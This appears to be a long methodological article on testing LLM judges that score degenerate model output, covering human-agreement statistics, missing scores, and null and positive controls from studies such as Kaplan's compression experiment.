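The middle column is more worrying for anyone measuring filler. Even with the best prompt, the judge penalised only a third of the answers with added vagueness or irrelevance. Showing it both versions together didn't solve the problem. When the judge had to pick the better one without explaining its choice, it consistently chose the original over the vague version in only 11 of 90 cases, compared with 73 of 91 for the incoherent answers.

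These were otherwise good answers with limited damage, and GPT-4 Turbo is a 2024 model. A current judge would probably do better, and almost any judge should do better on a whole page of nonsense. The results apply most directly to the early stages of damage, when a steered or compressed model has started to become less coherent but still writes mostly normal text.

Sometimes the judge's explanation mentions an error that isn't reflected in its score. Doddapaneni and colleagues took the explanations for damaged answers that had kept their original score and used another model to search them for reported mistakes. Counting the mistakes it found as detections improved the results only a little. In early tests on transcripts of AI agents, Dev and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning often disagreed with its score, so they replaced it with Claude Opus 4.5, which did not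 have this problem. Researchers who save the explanations can easily look for such cases, for example by searching for the word "repetitive" in the explanations for responses that scored 8 or more.

Random spelling errors show how a judge's skill at reading can work against it. Walsh and Ivan changed, deleted or inserted characters at random in their students' answers:

| Chance of an error at each character | Average score | *d* |
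|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.11 | – |
| 10% | 3.21 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 3.08 | −0.02 |
| 30% | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| 50% | 1.70 | −1.28 |

At 30%, one example sentence begins "These esflts indicape that ofur ecsrind sytv". A person can barely read this, but the average score fell by only 0.13 points. The models could apparently still recover the student's meaning, and the system was supposed to ignore spelling, so this is the behaviour its developers wanted.

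In a test for degenerate text, the same ability would be a weakness. A damaged model could garble almost a third of its characters and still score nearly as well as an intact one. Its score could then drop sharply between 30% and 40% garbling, making a gradual decline in the text look like a sudden failure of the model. Explicitly instructing the judge to penalise garbled words might prevent this.

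### Odd sentences that make sense

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss unusual text as nonsense. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, collected 200 strange sentences from five research datasets. People and two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, rated how much sense each sentence made, from 1 to 7. The models then wrote a short context in which the sentence might make sense, and people and models rated it again.

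Without a context, people gave the sentences an average rating of about 3.9, near the middle of the scale. Both models rated them much lower, most often 1 for Llama and 2 for Phi. With a context, the human average rose to about 5.3 or 5.4, depending on which model wrote the context. Both people who rated "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" gave it a 1 at first, but its rating rose to 6 when the context described lightning that made the figures in the picture appear to move. No context made "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall" sensible.

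The human ratings are a weak standard. Two people rated each sentence with each context, and their ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.164. People also saw sentences with and without contexts in turn, which may have encouraged them to imagine a context when there was none. The models got no such hint, so the study's design may partly explain why their ratings were lower than people's.

Even so, the effect of context is large enough to matter for coherence scores. A judge that doesn't see the request might give a strange line from a ghost story the same low score as real nonsense. But context can also make a judge too lenient. With a context, Phi gave the top rating 18 times as often as Llama did. And when Olsen and Padó gave Phi a context that it had written itself, it rated all the sentences almost the same, however low it had rated them alone. A judge like this might not penalize real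 nonsense if the rest of the response offered some explanation for it.

### When the judge itself breaks down

Sometimes a judge doesn't return a usable score. In early comparisons by Zheng and colleagues, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 gave answers in the wrong format between 1.2% and 3.8% of the time, while GPT-4 never did. The problem still occurs with newer models.

Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, asked eight recent models to assess machine-written code comments in five languages. Each judge had to return a list of errors and an overall verdict in JSON. Most had low failure rates, but gpt-oss-20b failed on more than 20% of prompts. The failures included broken JSON, refusals, and repetition that continued until the judge reached the 10,000-token limit.

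Judges, like other models, can start looping at low temperatures. Katzy and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0 to make the results reproducible. Soumik chose 0.1 to avoid the degenerate output that judges occasionally produced at 0. A looping response might increase the risk, because the judge has just read the repetitions and may continue them. None of these experiments tested this.

A judge's empty answers are harder to notice than malformed ones. When Katzy and colleagues asked one large Qwen3 model to reason step by step before giving its verdict, more than 60% of its answers in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch were valid JSON with empty fields. A program that checks only for valid JSON could take an empty list of errors to mean that there were none, and record the text as perfect. Checking that each answer also contains a verdict would prevent this.

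### How missing scores distort an average

Dropping failed judgments raises the average score if judgments fail more often on broken text, and the increase can be large enough to reverse a comparison.

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 responses at each of two steering strengths. Intact responses would score 9 and broken ones would score 1, but the judge doesn't always return a score:

| | Weaker steering | Stronger steering |
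|---|---|---|
| Intact responses | 800 | 700 |
| Broken responses | 200 | 300 |
| Intact responses without a score | 2% | 2% |
| Broken responses without a score | 40% | 80% |
| Average if every response had a score | 7.40 | 6.60 |
| Average of the scores that the judge returned | 7.94 | 8.36 |

Stronger steering breaks more responses, but the reported average goes up because the judge failed to score most of the broken ones and the average leaves them out. More runs would not correct this, because the judge would fail to score the same kinds of response each time.

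A researcher can check how much the missing scores might matter by filling them all in with the lowest possible score and then with the highest. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average would lie between 7.18 and 8.14 for weaker steering and between 6.23 and 8.77 for stronger steering. These ranges overlap, so a researcher can't tell from these scores which strength is better. If only 1% of the scores were missing, each range would be at most 0.1 points wide, and the missing scores would hardly matter.

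There is little direct evidence on whether broken text causes more failures. In Olsen and Padó's study, both small models returned a score for every odd sentence when it appeared alone. When the sentence came with a context, Llama failed to give a valid score twice and Phi ten times, out of 800 attempts each. Nonsense alone evidently doesn't stop a judge from answering, but a single odd sentence is much easier to process than thousands of tokens of looping text. Katzy and colleagues break down their failures only by judge, language and prompt, so their results don't show whether the worst comments caused more of them.

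Giving every failed judgment a 0 would be no safer than dropping it. The Qwen3 judge had trouble with Dutch, so Dutch comments would have received terrible scores because of the judge's problem. Retrying with a slightly different prompt is a better first step. Olsen and Padó requested each rating with two different wordings, and when one produced no valid score, they used the other. If both attempts fail, a person can read the response, which should be manageable for 20 failures. With 254, as in the example with stronger steering, the researcher probably needs a different judge.

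## How are the scores checked against human raters?

Perturbation tests show whether a judge reacts to damage that researchers add on purpose, but not whether its scores match readers' judgments of text that a model degraded on its own. To check that, researchers need people to rate some of the same responses the judge scored. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) recommends collecting such ratings for each new task before using a judge on it.

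A researcher picks a sample of responses and has at least two people rate each one using the judge's rubric, without seeing the judge's scores. The researcher then compares the judge's scores with the people's, and the people's scores with one another. Small decisions in this process can make a judge look much better than it is.

### Choosing the responses

A random sample often contains too few failures to estimate a judge's detection rate precisely. If 5% of a model's responses are degenerate, a sample of 200 will include about 10 of them. A judge that finds 6 of those 10 has an estimated detection rate of 60%, but its true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to over 80%.

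Researchers can therefore include extra responses that are likely to be degenerate, as long as they correct for this afterwards. Suppose a judge has scored 10,000 responses, and people rate 200 that scored below 3 and 200 that scored 3 or above:

| | Scored below 3 | Scored 3 or above |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 400 | 9,600 |
| Responses that people rated | 200 | 200 |
| Responses that people called degenerate | 150 | 4 |
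| Number that each rated response represents | 2 | 48 |
| Estimated degenerate responses in total | 300 | 192 |

Before reweighting, the judge appears to have found 150 of 154 failures, or 97%. But each high-scoring response in the sample represents 48 responses, while each low-scoring one represents 2. After reweighting, the judge found about 300 of 492 failures, or 61%.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the four failures people found among the high-scoring responses. The estimate would be 76% if they had found two and 51% if they had found six. Having people rate more of the high-scoring responses would make sense, even though most will be fine.

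A researcher could also pick the extra responses for having many repeated word sequences or reaching the length limit, rather than for a low score from the judge. The same correction works if the researcher knows how many responses each group contains. Broken text from a different model is harder to use, because no weight can turn it into an estimate for the original model.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to choose a sample. Several other models first score the whole collection, and a program calculates the average correlation between their scores and the judge's. The program then draws 20 random samples and keeps the one whose average correlation is closest to that of the whole collection. People rate only that sample. Across 15 datasets, this method reduced the average error in the estimated agreement between judge and people by 18.7%, compared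 with an ordinary random sample.

The method is designed to estimate overall agreement, not to find rare failures. It also relies on the other models' scores, so if they miss filler just as the judge does, the method won't ensure that the sample includes enough of it.

### Giving people and the judge the same task

If an LLM judge and human raters had different instructions, a comparison of their scores is hard to interpret, because the instructions may have caused any disagreement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* gives an example from SummEval, a popular collection of news summaries with human ratings. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored them from 1 to 5. Later researchers tested judges against those ratings, but had the judges score summaries one at a time or in pairs, sometimes on scales of 1–3 or 1–100. One paper gave the judge no definition of fluency, and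 another made up its own.

Human raters also need to see the same material as the judge. Suppose a user asks about tax and the model replies with a recipe for onion soup. If only the raters see the question, they will give the reply a low score, while the judge will reasonably give it a high one. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem when testing a judge for military planning documents. The judge checked each document against a list of requirements without reading the source material, so the four human planners who graded the same documents weren't given it either.

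Raters shouldn't see the judge's scores, because a rater who sees an 8 may look for reasons to agree with it. For the same reason, they shouldn't know which model or steering strength produced a response.

With only one human rater, any mismatch with the judge could be either side's mistake. A second rater lets the researcher estimate how much of the disagreement comes from the judge. The researcher should calculate how well the people agree before they discuss their differences, since agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of how clear the rubric was.

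A single human score, like a judge's, mixes different failures. In *Scarecrow*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2022) instead had people mark faulty passages in machine-written text and name the type of error. Three of their categories, "redundant", "incoherent" and "off-prompt", roughly match looping, nonsense and off-task filler. With labels like these, a researcher can calculate agreement separately for each failure, which is useful because people may agree much more about loops than about filler.

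### Agreement when failures are rare

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of responses to which the judge and a person gave the same label. Suppose that people call 50 of 1,000 responses degenerate. The judge finds 30 of those 50 and wrongly flags 20 others:

| | People: degenerate | People: intact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: degenerate | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Judge: intact | 20 | 930 | 950 |
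| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge and the human raters agree on 960 of the 1,000 responses (96%), with 30 flagged by both and 930 by neither. However, the judge misses 20 of the 50 failures that the human raters flagged (40%). Because failures are rare in this sample, a judge that never flagged anything would reach 95% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

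$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement we'd expect if the judge flagged the same number of responses at random. In the example, both the judge and the human raters call 5% of responses degenerate, so *p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. For the judge that never flags anything, the observed and expected agreement are both 0.95, so kappa is 0.

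Kappa exposes the useless judge, but it doesn't distinguish missed failures from false alarms. A third judge might find all 50 failures and wrongly flag 64 intact responses:

| Judge | Failures found (of 50) | Intact responses flagged (of 950) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 20 | 96.0% | 0.58 |
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Flags more readily | 50 | 64 | 93.6% | 0.58 |

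The third judge has the same kappa as the first and the lowest percentage agreement, but it is the only one that misses no degenerate responses. Someone who plans to reread every flagged response would probably prefer it.

Two other figures make the difference clear. Recall is the share of real failures that the judge finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The original judge has a recall of 60% and a precision of 60%. The third has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50 / 114, or 44%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

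$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is 0.60 for the original judge and 0.61 for the third, so F1, like kappa, may not show the difference between them. It is better to report precision and recall as well.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are. Suppose the original judge scores 10,000 responses from a model that fails less often, and only 100 of them are degenerate. If it makes mistakes at the same rates as before, it will find 60 of the failures and wrongly flag about 208 intact responses. Percentage agreement rises to 97.5%, while kappa falls to 0.32. The judge hasn't changed, so a difference in kappa between two models with very different failure rates doesn't reflect only the judge's skill.

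### Counting near misses

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which makes little sense on an ordered scale. Calling a broken response "partly damaged" is a smaller mistake than calling it "intact". Weighted kappa takes the size of each disagreement into account:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

*O*<sub>ij</sub> is the observed share of responses that people put in category *i* and the judge put in category *j*, *E*<sub>ij</sub> is the share expected by chance, and *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the penalty for that disagreement. The penalty is often the squared distance between the categories, so a two-step error counts four times as much as a one-step error.

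In an example with 100 responses, people label 60 intact, 20 partly damaged and 20 broken. Judge A labels 10 of the broken responses partly damaged and 10 of the partly damaged ones broken. Judge B labels 10 of the broken responses intact and 10 of the intact ones broken. Both judges match the human labels on 80 responses and have an ordinary kappa of 0.64. Weighted kappa with squared penalties counts larger disagreements more heavily, and it is 0.84 for judge A and 0.38 for judge B.

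Judge A is clearly better at describing the overall damage. But both judges miss 10 of the 20 broken responses, which matters if the researcher only wants to count them, and the weighted kappa of 0.84 does not show this. The two kappa values also depend on the penalty for disagreement. They become 0.75 and 0.50 if the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between the ratings instead of its square. A paper that reports a weighted kappa should therefore state which weights it used.

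### High correlations from easy cases

For scores on a longer scale, researchers often report a correlation. Rank correlation compares only the order of the responses. When there are no ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a response's two ranks and *n* is the number of responses. Like ordinary correlation, it ignores how severe the judge is. Like the intraclass correlation, it can also be high because a few responses are very easy to rank.

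Here are six responses, two of which have broken down completely:

| Response | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| "and and and" | 0 | 0 |
| A page of random words | 1 | 1 |
| Frequent repetition | 5 | 7 |
| A confusing middle section | 6 | 5 |
| Some unnecessary filler | 7 | 8 |
| One awkward sentence | 8 | 6 |

The differences in rank are 0, 0, 2, 1, 1 and 2, so their squares add up to 10. The rank correlation is 1 − 60/210, or 0.71, and the ordinary correlation is 0.91. Both are high, but among the last four responses alone, both are exactly 0. The judge can distinguish collapsed text from readable text, but in this sample it can't order the readable responses.

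A researcher could calculate a second correlation between the judge's scores and the human raters' scores, leaving out the obvious breakdowns. It will usually be lower, even for a good judge, because responses of similar quality are harder to rank. The fair comparison is with how well two people agree on those same responses.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites a finding by Elangovan and colleagues that a judge's correlation with human raters can also look artificially high when the raters are unsure. A vague rubric could therefore make a judge seem more accurate than it is by leaving raters unsure. Reporting results separately for responses on which raters agreed and those on which they disagreed would help reveal this.

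### How good are the human ratings?

People can be surprisingly bad at finding poor text. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, tested this with the SummEval summaries. (They are a different group from the one that compared grading scales.) Three developers of summarisation systems had rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and a rating of 3 or below counted as poor. Li and colleagues then checked how well crowdworkers and GPT-4 could pick out the summaries that the developers had rated poor:

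| Quality | Poor summaries | Crowdworkers' precision | Crowdworkers' recall | GPT-4's precision | GPT-4's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 46% | 22% | 79% | 48% |
| Consistency with the article | 9.6% | 8% | 17% | 65% | 71% |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 9% | 30% | 52% | 43% |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 24% | 17% | 44% | 69% |

Flagging summaries at random would give a precision about equal to the share of poor summaries. The crowdworkers' precision was barely higher than that on any quality, and slightly lower on consistency. If a researcher had used their ratings as the human standard, a good judge would have appeared to perform terribly.

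GPT-4 did much better, but it still missed more than half of the summaries with poor coherence or fluency, the two qualities closest to degeneration. All the other models Li and colleagues tested also generally did much better on acceptable summaries than on poor ones. Newer judges may find more of the poor summaries.

Averaging several judges helped only if the judges were good. For coherence, Li and colleagues calculated F1 separately for acceptable and poor summaries and averaged the two. A panel of GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet scored 0.76, compared with 0.74 for its best member alone. A panel of three weaker models scored 0.63, below its best member's 0.70.

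In 5% of the fluency examples that Li and colleagues reviewed, the developers had mistakenly accepted summaries with spelling errors that the models had detected. A few such mistakes have little effect on a judge's measured precision when half the texts are poor, but they can noticeably lower it when only 7% are, even though the judge was right.

Careful raters also disagree with one another. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 20 graduate students compare pairs of answers to 50 questions. Two students judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders. The two students' verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and for 33.2% when all the answers came from one model.

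Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts conflicted for 7.2% and 25.0% of pairs in the full test. Feng and colleagues compared the model with itself but the students with one another, so these figures don't show that the model is more reliable than people. Two sensible people can prefer different answers for good reasons. The students did disagree less on easier pairs, which is encouraging for work on degenerate text because telling a collapsed answer from an intact one should be easier still.

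### Checking who produced a label

Feng and colleagues also give an example from JudgeLM-100K, a dataset for training judges. A user asks whether eating too many eggs can cause diarrhoea. One answer is just "no". The other is a jumble of unrelated questions about barking dogs, sunburn, mattresses and pillowcases, and it breaks off mid-sentence. On a scale from 1 to 10, the short answer scores 2 and the jumble scores 4.

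The jumble repeats the user's question near the end and answers it properly, which may explain some of its score. But it is still hard to justify scoring it twice as high as a direct answer.

GPT-4 generated the scores in JudgeLM-100K, so this mistake was GPT-4's, although Feng and colleagues discuss it as an example of human bias in training data. If a new judge agreed closely with these labels, that would show only that it scored like GPT-4, including GPT-4's mistakes.

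Another example from the dataset looks even more like the output of a damaged model. The user asks for a title for an article about technology and the music industry. Both answers give a suitable title, but one stops there and the other continues with unrelated instructions, a poem about the moon and part of an essay on global warming. Both have a score of 10. Training or testing a judge on such labels would not reward it for penalising text that continues long after the answer.

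### How closely do judges match people?

Bavaresco and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons, testing 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, which combines 20 sets of human ratings and has more than 70,000 items. GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.28 when choosing a category and a rank correlation of 0.50 when giving a graded score.

Agreement varies greatly between tasks, which these averages don't show. On one set of dialogue ratings, GPT-4o's rank correlation with people was 0.69, fairly close to the 0.79 for a single person compared with the whole group. On another, it was 0.22, while a single person reached 0.61. The human figures are probably slightly too high, because each person is compared with a group rating that includes their own.

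When a model failed to give a valid rating, Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random one, which is unusual. This adds noise, but a judge can't improve its results by failing to rate difficult items.

Every model agreed with human raters more closely on human-written text than on machine-written text. The two kinds of text came from different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But degenerate text is written by machines, so the better results may not apply to it. The models also agreed more with non-experts than with experts, at least on graded scores. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models do, but they did not test this.

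These are results for 2024 models, and stronger judges may now do better. A more recent experiment, from September 2026, used small judges that people can run on their own computers. For *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people rated the 300 answers from 0 to 100, and two judges rated each answer three times:

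| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score compared with people | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

Llama was more consistent than the other judge but less accurate. If its usual error applied to an answer that people rated 35, it would score it about 58, enough to pass a coherence threshold of 50. The two judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.531, more strongly than either judge's did with human ratings, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that their scores are accurate.

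The human raters in this study agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters. The paper doesn't identify the raters, and it describes a detailed rubric for the LLM judges but only a general quality scale for the people. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between the people and the LLM judges.

GPT-2's answers probably included plenty of broken text, but the paper does not report separate results for broken text. Both judges' scores were furthest from the human scores when GPT-2 ran at a low temperature, which encourages looping. The judges may have been too lenient towards repetitive answers, but they could equally have misjudged something else. The longest answer was only 365 characters, too short to resemble a loop that runs for thousands of tokens.

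### When is a judge good enough?

A judge can't be expected to agree perfectly with people who don't agree with one another. For MA-Bench, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore require a judge's kappa with the majority of experts to be at least as high as the experts' average kappa with one another. They also require an F1 of at least 0.80 for finding failed requirements.

The test used 190 verdicts by four planners with professional military training, whose average kappa with one another was 0.43. The chosen judge, GPT-5.6, passed with a kappa of 0.54 with the majority verdict and an F1 of 0.82.

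The first part of the rule favours the judge, because a majority verdict is usually more stable than one person's opinion and so is easier to agree with. The comparison with the majority also leaves out the 26 verdicts on which the planners were evenly split. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison, in which they removed one planner at a time and measured how well the judge and the removed planner each agreed with the majority of the other three. The judge's average kappa was 0.46 and the removed planner's was 0.52, so the judge did slightly worse than another expert on this test.

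The F1 requirement is less demanding than it looks. According to the planners, 66% of the verdicts with a majority were failures. A judge that failed everything would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 66% and an F1 of about 0.80. The kappa requirement rules out such a judge, because its kappa would be 0.

The same F1 requirement of 0.80 could be very strict on degenerate text. If 5% of responses are degenerate, a judge that flags everything has an F1 of 0.10. The judge that found 30 of 50 failures and raised 20 false alarms would score 0.60 and fail. A researcher who borrows this rule should decide how many missed failures are acceptable instead of copying the 0.80.

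The rule also becomes easier to pass when the experts disagree more. If two people have a kappa of 0.2 on whether a response contains too much filler, a judge needs only 0.2 to match them. Agreement that low would be a reason to rewrite the rubric rather than accept the judge. It is also safer to choose the judge's prompt using one set of human ratings and measure its agreement on another. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues picked the better of two prompts using the same 190 verdicts, so the 0.54 may be slightly too high.

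### Human checks on broken text

Most of the human ratings described here are of ordinary summaries, dialogues or planning documents, so they can't show how well a coherence score detects looping, nonsense or filler.

The human checks in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* and in Park and colleagues' study provide more direct evidence. But neither study tested the 0–100 coherence prompt, so their results can't support a particular threshold on that scale.

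A direct check of such a threshold would report results for each kind of failure. Suppose people find 100 degenerate responses, and the judge scores 85 of them below the threshold:

| Failure | Found by people | Below the judge's threshold | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | 70 | 68 | 97% |
| Nonsense | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Off-task filler | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 85 | 85% |

The overall recall of 85% is high only because most of the failures were loops. If a different steering method produced mainly filler, the same judge and threshold would miss nearly all of it.

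## How can a judge be tested without human labels?

Human ratings take time to collect, and the raters may disagree or miss errors. A researcher can learn a lot about a judge without them by testing it on comparisons whose results are known in advance. If two sets of responses come from the same model, their average scores should be nearly equal. If the researcher deliberately damages one set, its scores should be worse.

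A null control is a comparison whose true difference is zero, and a positive control is one with a known loss. In September 2026, Kaplan used both in an experiment to measure how much quality a model loses when engineers make it cheaper to run. The main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 220 prompts: 40 requests for explanations in English and 40 in Chinese, 60 short programming tasks, 40 arithmetic word problems, and 40 harder maths and programming problems with checkable answers.

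Claude Sonnet 5 rated each response from 1 (unusable) to 7 (complete and correct). A 5 allows "slight redundancy", and a 4 covers text that repeats itself or drifts from the question. The judge also marked a response as "derailed" if it looped, abandoned the topic, became garbled or ran on without concluding.

### Two samples from one model

For each prompt, Kaplan sampled the unmodified model twice and each altered version once. An altered version's score was its rating minus the average of the two unmodified ratings. For example, if the unmodified responses got 7 and 5 and the altered one got 4, the score was −2. An unusually weak unmodified response makes every altered version look better than it is, and averaging two responses reduces this effect.

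The two ordinary responses also serve as the first null control, because their expected difference is zero under any judge, however biased. Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and the judge gives every short answer a 4 and every long one a 7. Four pairs are equally likely:

| First response | Second response | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|
| Short, 4 | Short, 4 | 0 |
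| Short, 4 | Long, 7 | +3 |
| Long, 7 | Short, 4 | −3 |
| Long, 7 | Long, 7 | 0 |

The average difference is 0. The judge has a strong bias, but both responses are equally likely to benefit from it. In general, if *A* and *B* are independent responses from the same model to the same prompt, and *S* is the judge's score, then

$$E[S(B) - S(A)] = E[S(B)] - E[S(A)] = 0$$

because *A* and *B* have the same distribution. This holds only if the experiment treats both sets alike. It would fail if the judge's provider updated it between the two sets, or if the researcher accidentally gave the second set a shorter length limit.

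A difference well away from zero is therefore a sign of a mistake in the experiment. A difference near zero doesn't show that the judge is good, since a judge that gave every response a 7 would also produce a difference of zero. In Kaplan's experiment, the second responses scored 0.05 points lower than the first on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.08.

The individual differences varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.94 points. To find out how much of this came from the judge, Kaplan had it rate 20% of the responses again. It gave the same rating 86% of the time and was never more than one point off. This implies judge noise of 0.26 points per rating, which Kaplan puts at 8% of the variance. But each difference involves two ratings, which together contain 0.37 points of judge noise, so the judge's share is closer to 15%. Either way, most of the variation came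 from the model writing a different response each time, so adding prompts would help more than finding a more consistent judge.

### A null control for the code

Researchers also need to check that their own software does no damage. Kaplan did this with speculative decoding, a way to speed up a model. A cheaper draft model proposes tokens, and the full model accepts each one with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

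where *p* is the probability that the full model gives the token and *q* is the probability that the draft model gives it. After a rejection, the full model picks a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had made too unlikely.

Suppose the full model would write "basil" 60% of the time and "mint" 40%, while the draft model proposes "basil" 80% of the time and "mint" 20%. The full model accepts three quarters of the "basil" proposals, so "basil" appears 60% of the time. The rejected 20% all become "mint", and the full model accepts every "mint" proposal, so "mint" appears 40% of the time. These are the same frequencies the full model would produce alone.

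If the ratings still differ by more than chance would explain, the likely causes are a bug or rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Kaplan found two defects this way while developing the experiment. On Qwen the difference was only +0.05, but on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, it was −0.14, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. Most of the loss was on the hard problems, where responses had also grown from 874 to 1,185 tokens on average. Kaplan could not establish the cause. One in twenty such intervals misses zero by chance, but the longer responses suggest that something may really have changed.

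In a steering experiment, a similar control would be to set the steering strength to zero and leave the rest of the steering code running.

### Known losses

For the positive controls, Kaplan used early exit, in which Qwen ran only the first 15 of its 28 layers for each token. In earlier runs, this had lowered the score by 1.05 points, or by 0.59 when the model regularly recomputed part of its stored work with all its layers. Kaplan recorded both figures as predictions before the new run.

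| Version of Qwen | Expected change | Average change | 95% interval | Derailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second ordinary sample | 0 | −0.05 | −0.18 to 0.08 | 0.0% |
| Strict speculative decoding | 0 | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.9% |
| 4-bit compression | – | +0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 1.8% |
| 3-bit compression | – | −0.70 | −0.85 to −0.55 | 4.1% |
| Early exit with recomputation | −0.59 | −1.07 | −1.26 to −0.87 | 10.9% |
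| Early exit without it | −1.05 | −1.67 | −1.90 to −1.43 | 18.6% |

The judge detected both losses and put them in the right order, but the measured losses were 1.8 and 1.6 times as large as predicted. Kaplan attributes this to the switch from greedy decoding to random sampling and the addition of the hard problems. That is plausible, since early exit lowered ratings by 2.54 points or more on the hard problems but only 0.69 to 1.16 on English prose. But the controls show only that the judge can detect a large loss, not that it measures the size correctly. The predictions also came from ratings in earlier runs, so comparing results with them can't reveal an error that judges make every time.

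Problems that have checkable answers provide more independent evidence. The unmodified model solved 19 of 27 maths problems in one sample and 15 in the other, while the early-exit versions solved 6 and 4. Across all the hard problems, correct answers averaged a rating of 6.07 and wrong ones 2.45, and no wrong answer scored 6 or higher. This is good evidence that the judge can spot wrong answers, but weaker evidence about how well it rates degenerate text, because a wrong answer may still be readable.

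### When are two methods equally good?

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. With only ten prompts and Kaplan's typical standard deviation of 0.84, an average loss of 0.3 points would have a 90% interval from about −0.8 to 0.2. The interval includes zero, so the loss isn't significant, but the true loss could easily be more than half a point.

An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any difference is small. Kaplan decided in advance that 0.3 points was the smallest difference that would matter in practice. A version counted as equivalent to the original only if the whole 90% interval for the difference between them lay between −0.3 and 0.3. The 4-bit version passed and the 3-bit version failed.

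How narrow the interval is depends on the number of prompts *n* and the standard deviation *s*. A 95% interval extends on each side of the average by about

$$1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 220 prompts this is 0.11 points. Narrowing it to 0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts, while 70 would be enough for 0.2.

Even a version that passes may break down occasionally, because rare failures barely move an average. The 4-bit version derailed in 4 of its 220 responses, whereas none of the 440 ordinary responses did. Some of this may be chance, since strict speculative decoding, which should change nothing, also derailed twice. But an average change of +0.01 wouldn't prompt anyone to investigate, which is a good reason to report the "derailed" flag separately.

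### Other judges, easy prompts and loops

Kaplan had two other models rate some of the same Qwen responses. Claude Opus 5 scored them 0.36 points lower on average than Sonnet did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them 0.02 points higher. Both ranked the altered versions in the same order as Sonnet did. The difference between Opus and Sonnet is larger than the equivalence bound, so the same judge should rate all the versions in a comparison.

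Many prompts were too easy to show small differences. Unmodified Qwen got the maximum score of 7 on 68% of all prompts and on every arithmetic problem. The judge could still detect serious errors in arithmetic. It rated all nine real arithmetic errors 4 or lower, and early exit without recomputation lost 1.24 points on arithmetic. Kaplan's conclusion that the judge could not measure arithmetic at all is therefore too strong.

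Llama's score fell by 1.84 points under 3-bit compression, much more than Qwen's. By Kaplan's word count, 23% of Llama's responses were repetitive, up from 7% before compression, while Qwen's share stayed at 1%. The judge marked 36.4% of the compressed Llama's responses as derailed, so it was probably reacting to more than exact repetition. Perplexity, where lower is better, would have favored such loops. In a pilot, one looping response had a perplexity of 1.151, compared with 1.239 for the reference response.

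### A judge that passes and still rewards filler

None of these controls tests how a judge treats filler. A judge could give clear answers a 6, broken ones a 2 and padded ones a 7, and still pass both the null and positive controls. Two samples from the same model would have the same average score, so the null control would show no difference. A badly damaged model would score four points lower, so the positive control would detect the damage. But if steering made a model pad every answer, the judge would score this as a one-point improvement.

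Kaplan's experiment probably would not have exposed such a judge, because none of the altered Qwen versions wrote much more than the original. Their responses averaged 365 to 414 tokens, compared with 395 for the original.

The hand check was too small to settle the matter. Kaplan read 32 randomly chosen responses, four from each version, and would not have disputed any of the ratings. When a check of *n* cases finds no errors, the highest error rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is

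$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

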